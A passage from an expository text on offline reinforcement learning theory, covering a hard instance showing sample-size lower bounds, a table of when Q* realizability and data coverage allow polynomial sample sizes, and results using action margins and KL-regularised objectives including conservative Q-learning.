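The learner does not know which of x and y is safe, which first action is better, or which middle states belong to which group. The data include both first actions and all middle states, but only z at the last stage. The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z, so the data cover it with a coefficient of 2.

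A class of four functions is realizable and complete. An optimal agent gets 1 at the last stage from either s_A or s_B, so every middle state has value 1. The four functions differ only in which of x and y is safe and which first action is better.

The learner has no data on x and y, so it has to play z at the end. This pays 1 after the better first action and nothing after the other, and a wrong first choice therefore costs 1 + Δ. There are two ways to find the better action. Comparing the immediate rewards takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Linking a first action to s_B requires the same middle state to occur in two separate tuples, which takes on the order of √|S| samples. The full theorem states that an expected loss of at most ε requires at least of order

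(1/ε)·min(√|S|, 1/Δ²)

samples, for a Δ of any size up to 1/4.

Confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ lowers the return by about 1 here, rather than by only Δ as in most problems, because Q* is defined by optimal play later on and the learner cannot play optimally at s_A. The learner may know Q*(u) and Q*(v) almost exactly and still not know which action is safe. The guarantee of Xie and colleagues does not apply, because the Q-function of a policy that always ends with z depends on the hidden groups and is not in F.

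A learner could identify the groups in this instance from complete trajectories, but Liu and colleagues extend the construction to longer problems in which even complete trajectories do not help. The minimum then also includes 2^H, where H is the number of steps, and the bound has an additional factor polynomial in H.

The next table, based on their overview, shows which combinations allow a polynomial sample size. The exception for linear classes comes from Golowich and Moitra (2024).

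| F contains | Complete | Data cover | Polynomial sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | No | Transitions from every state | Yes |
| Q^π for every policy | No | All policies | No |
| Q* | Yes | All policies | Yes |
| Q^π for every policy | Yes | An optimal policy | Yes |
| Q* | Yes | An optimal policy | Not in general, but yes for linear classes |

### When Q* and partial coverage are enough

Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make learning possible. Their bound on the loss has two parts, the error in estimating Q* and the difficulty of choosing one policy that does well for every Q* still consistent with the data. In the hard instance, completeness keeps the estimation error small, and the difficulty of choosing a policy causes the failure.

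The usual form of pessimism for Q* can make the second part unnecessarily large. Suppose two candidate functions remain for a single decision between actions x and y. The first gives them values 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The pessimistic choice is the second function, because its maximum is lower. Its greedy action is y, which loses 1 if the first function is correct, whereas x loses at most 0.02 under either function. Their algorithm searches for a policy, possibly randomised, that limits the worst-case loss in this way, but it allows larger losses for candidate MDPs whose own optimal policies the data cover poorly.

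A lower limit Δ on the margins between actions makes the choice manageable. Combined with completeness, their bounds give a sample size of order

H⁵·C_π*·ln(|F||G|/δ)/(Δ²ε²),

where C_π* is the coefficient of an optimal policy, if the learner sets one parameter according to Δ. If Δ is unknown, a fixed setting of the parameter gives Δ⁴ in place of Δ². The lower bound also contains 1/Δ², but it grows only as 1/ε, so the best dependence on ε remains open.

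No margin is needed if the learner maximises a regularised objective, the return minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and a reference policy. The optimal policy then changes smoothly with Q*, so small errors in estimating Q* change the policy only slightly. Liu and colleagues obtain a sample size of order 1/ε² for this objective, compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work. They also give the first such guarantee beyond the tabular setting for conservative Q-learning, a widely used method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data.

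The constants deteriorate quickly as the regularisation becomes weaker. The factor that multiplies the estimation error is

3(1 + 4H/α)(1 + H³/α),

which is about 12 million for H = 10 and α = 0.1.
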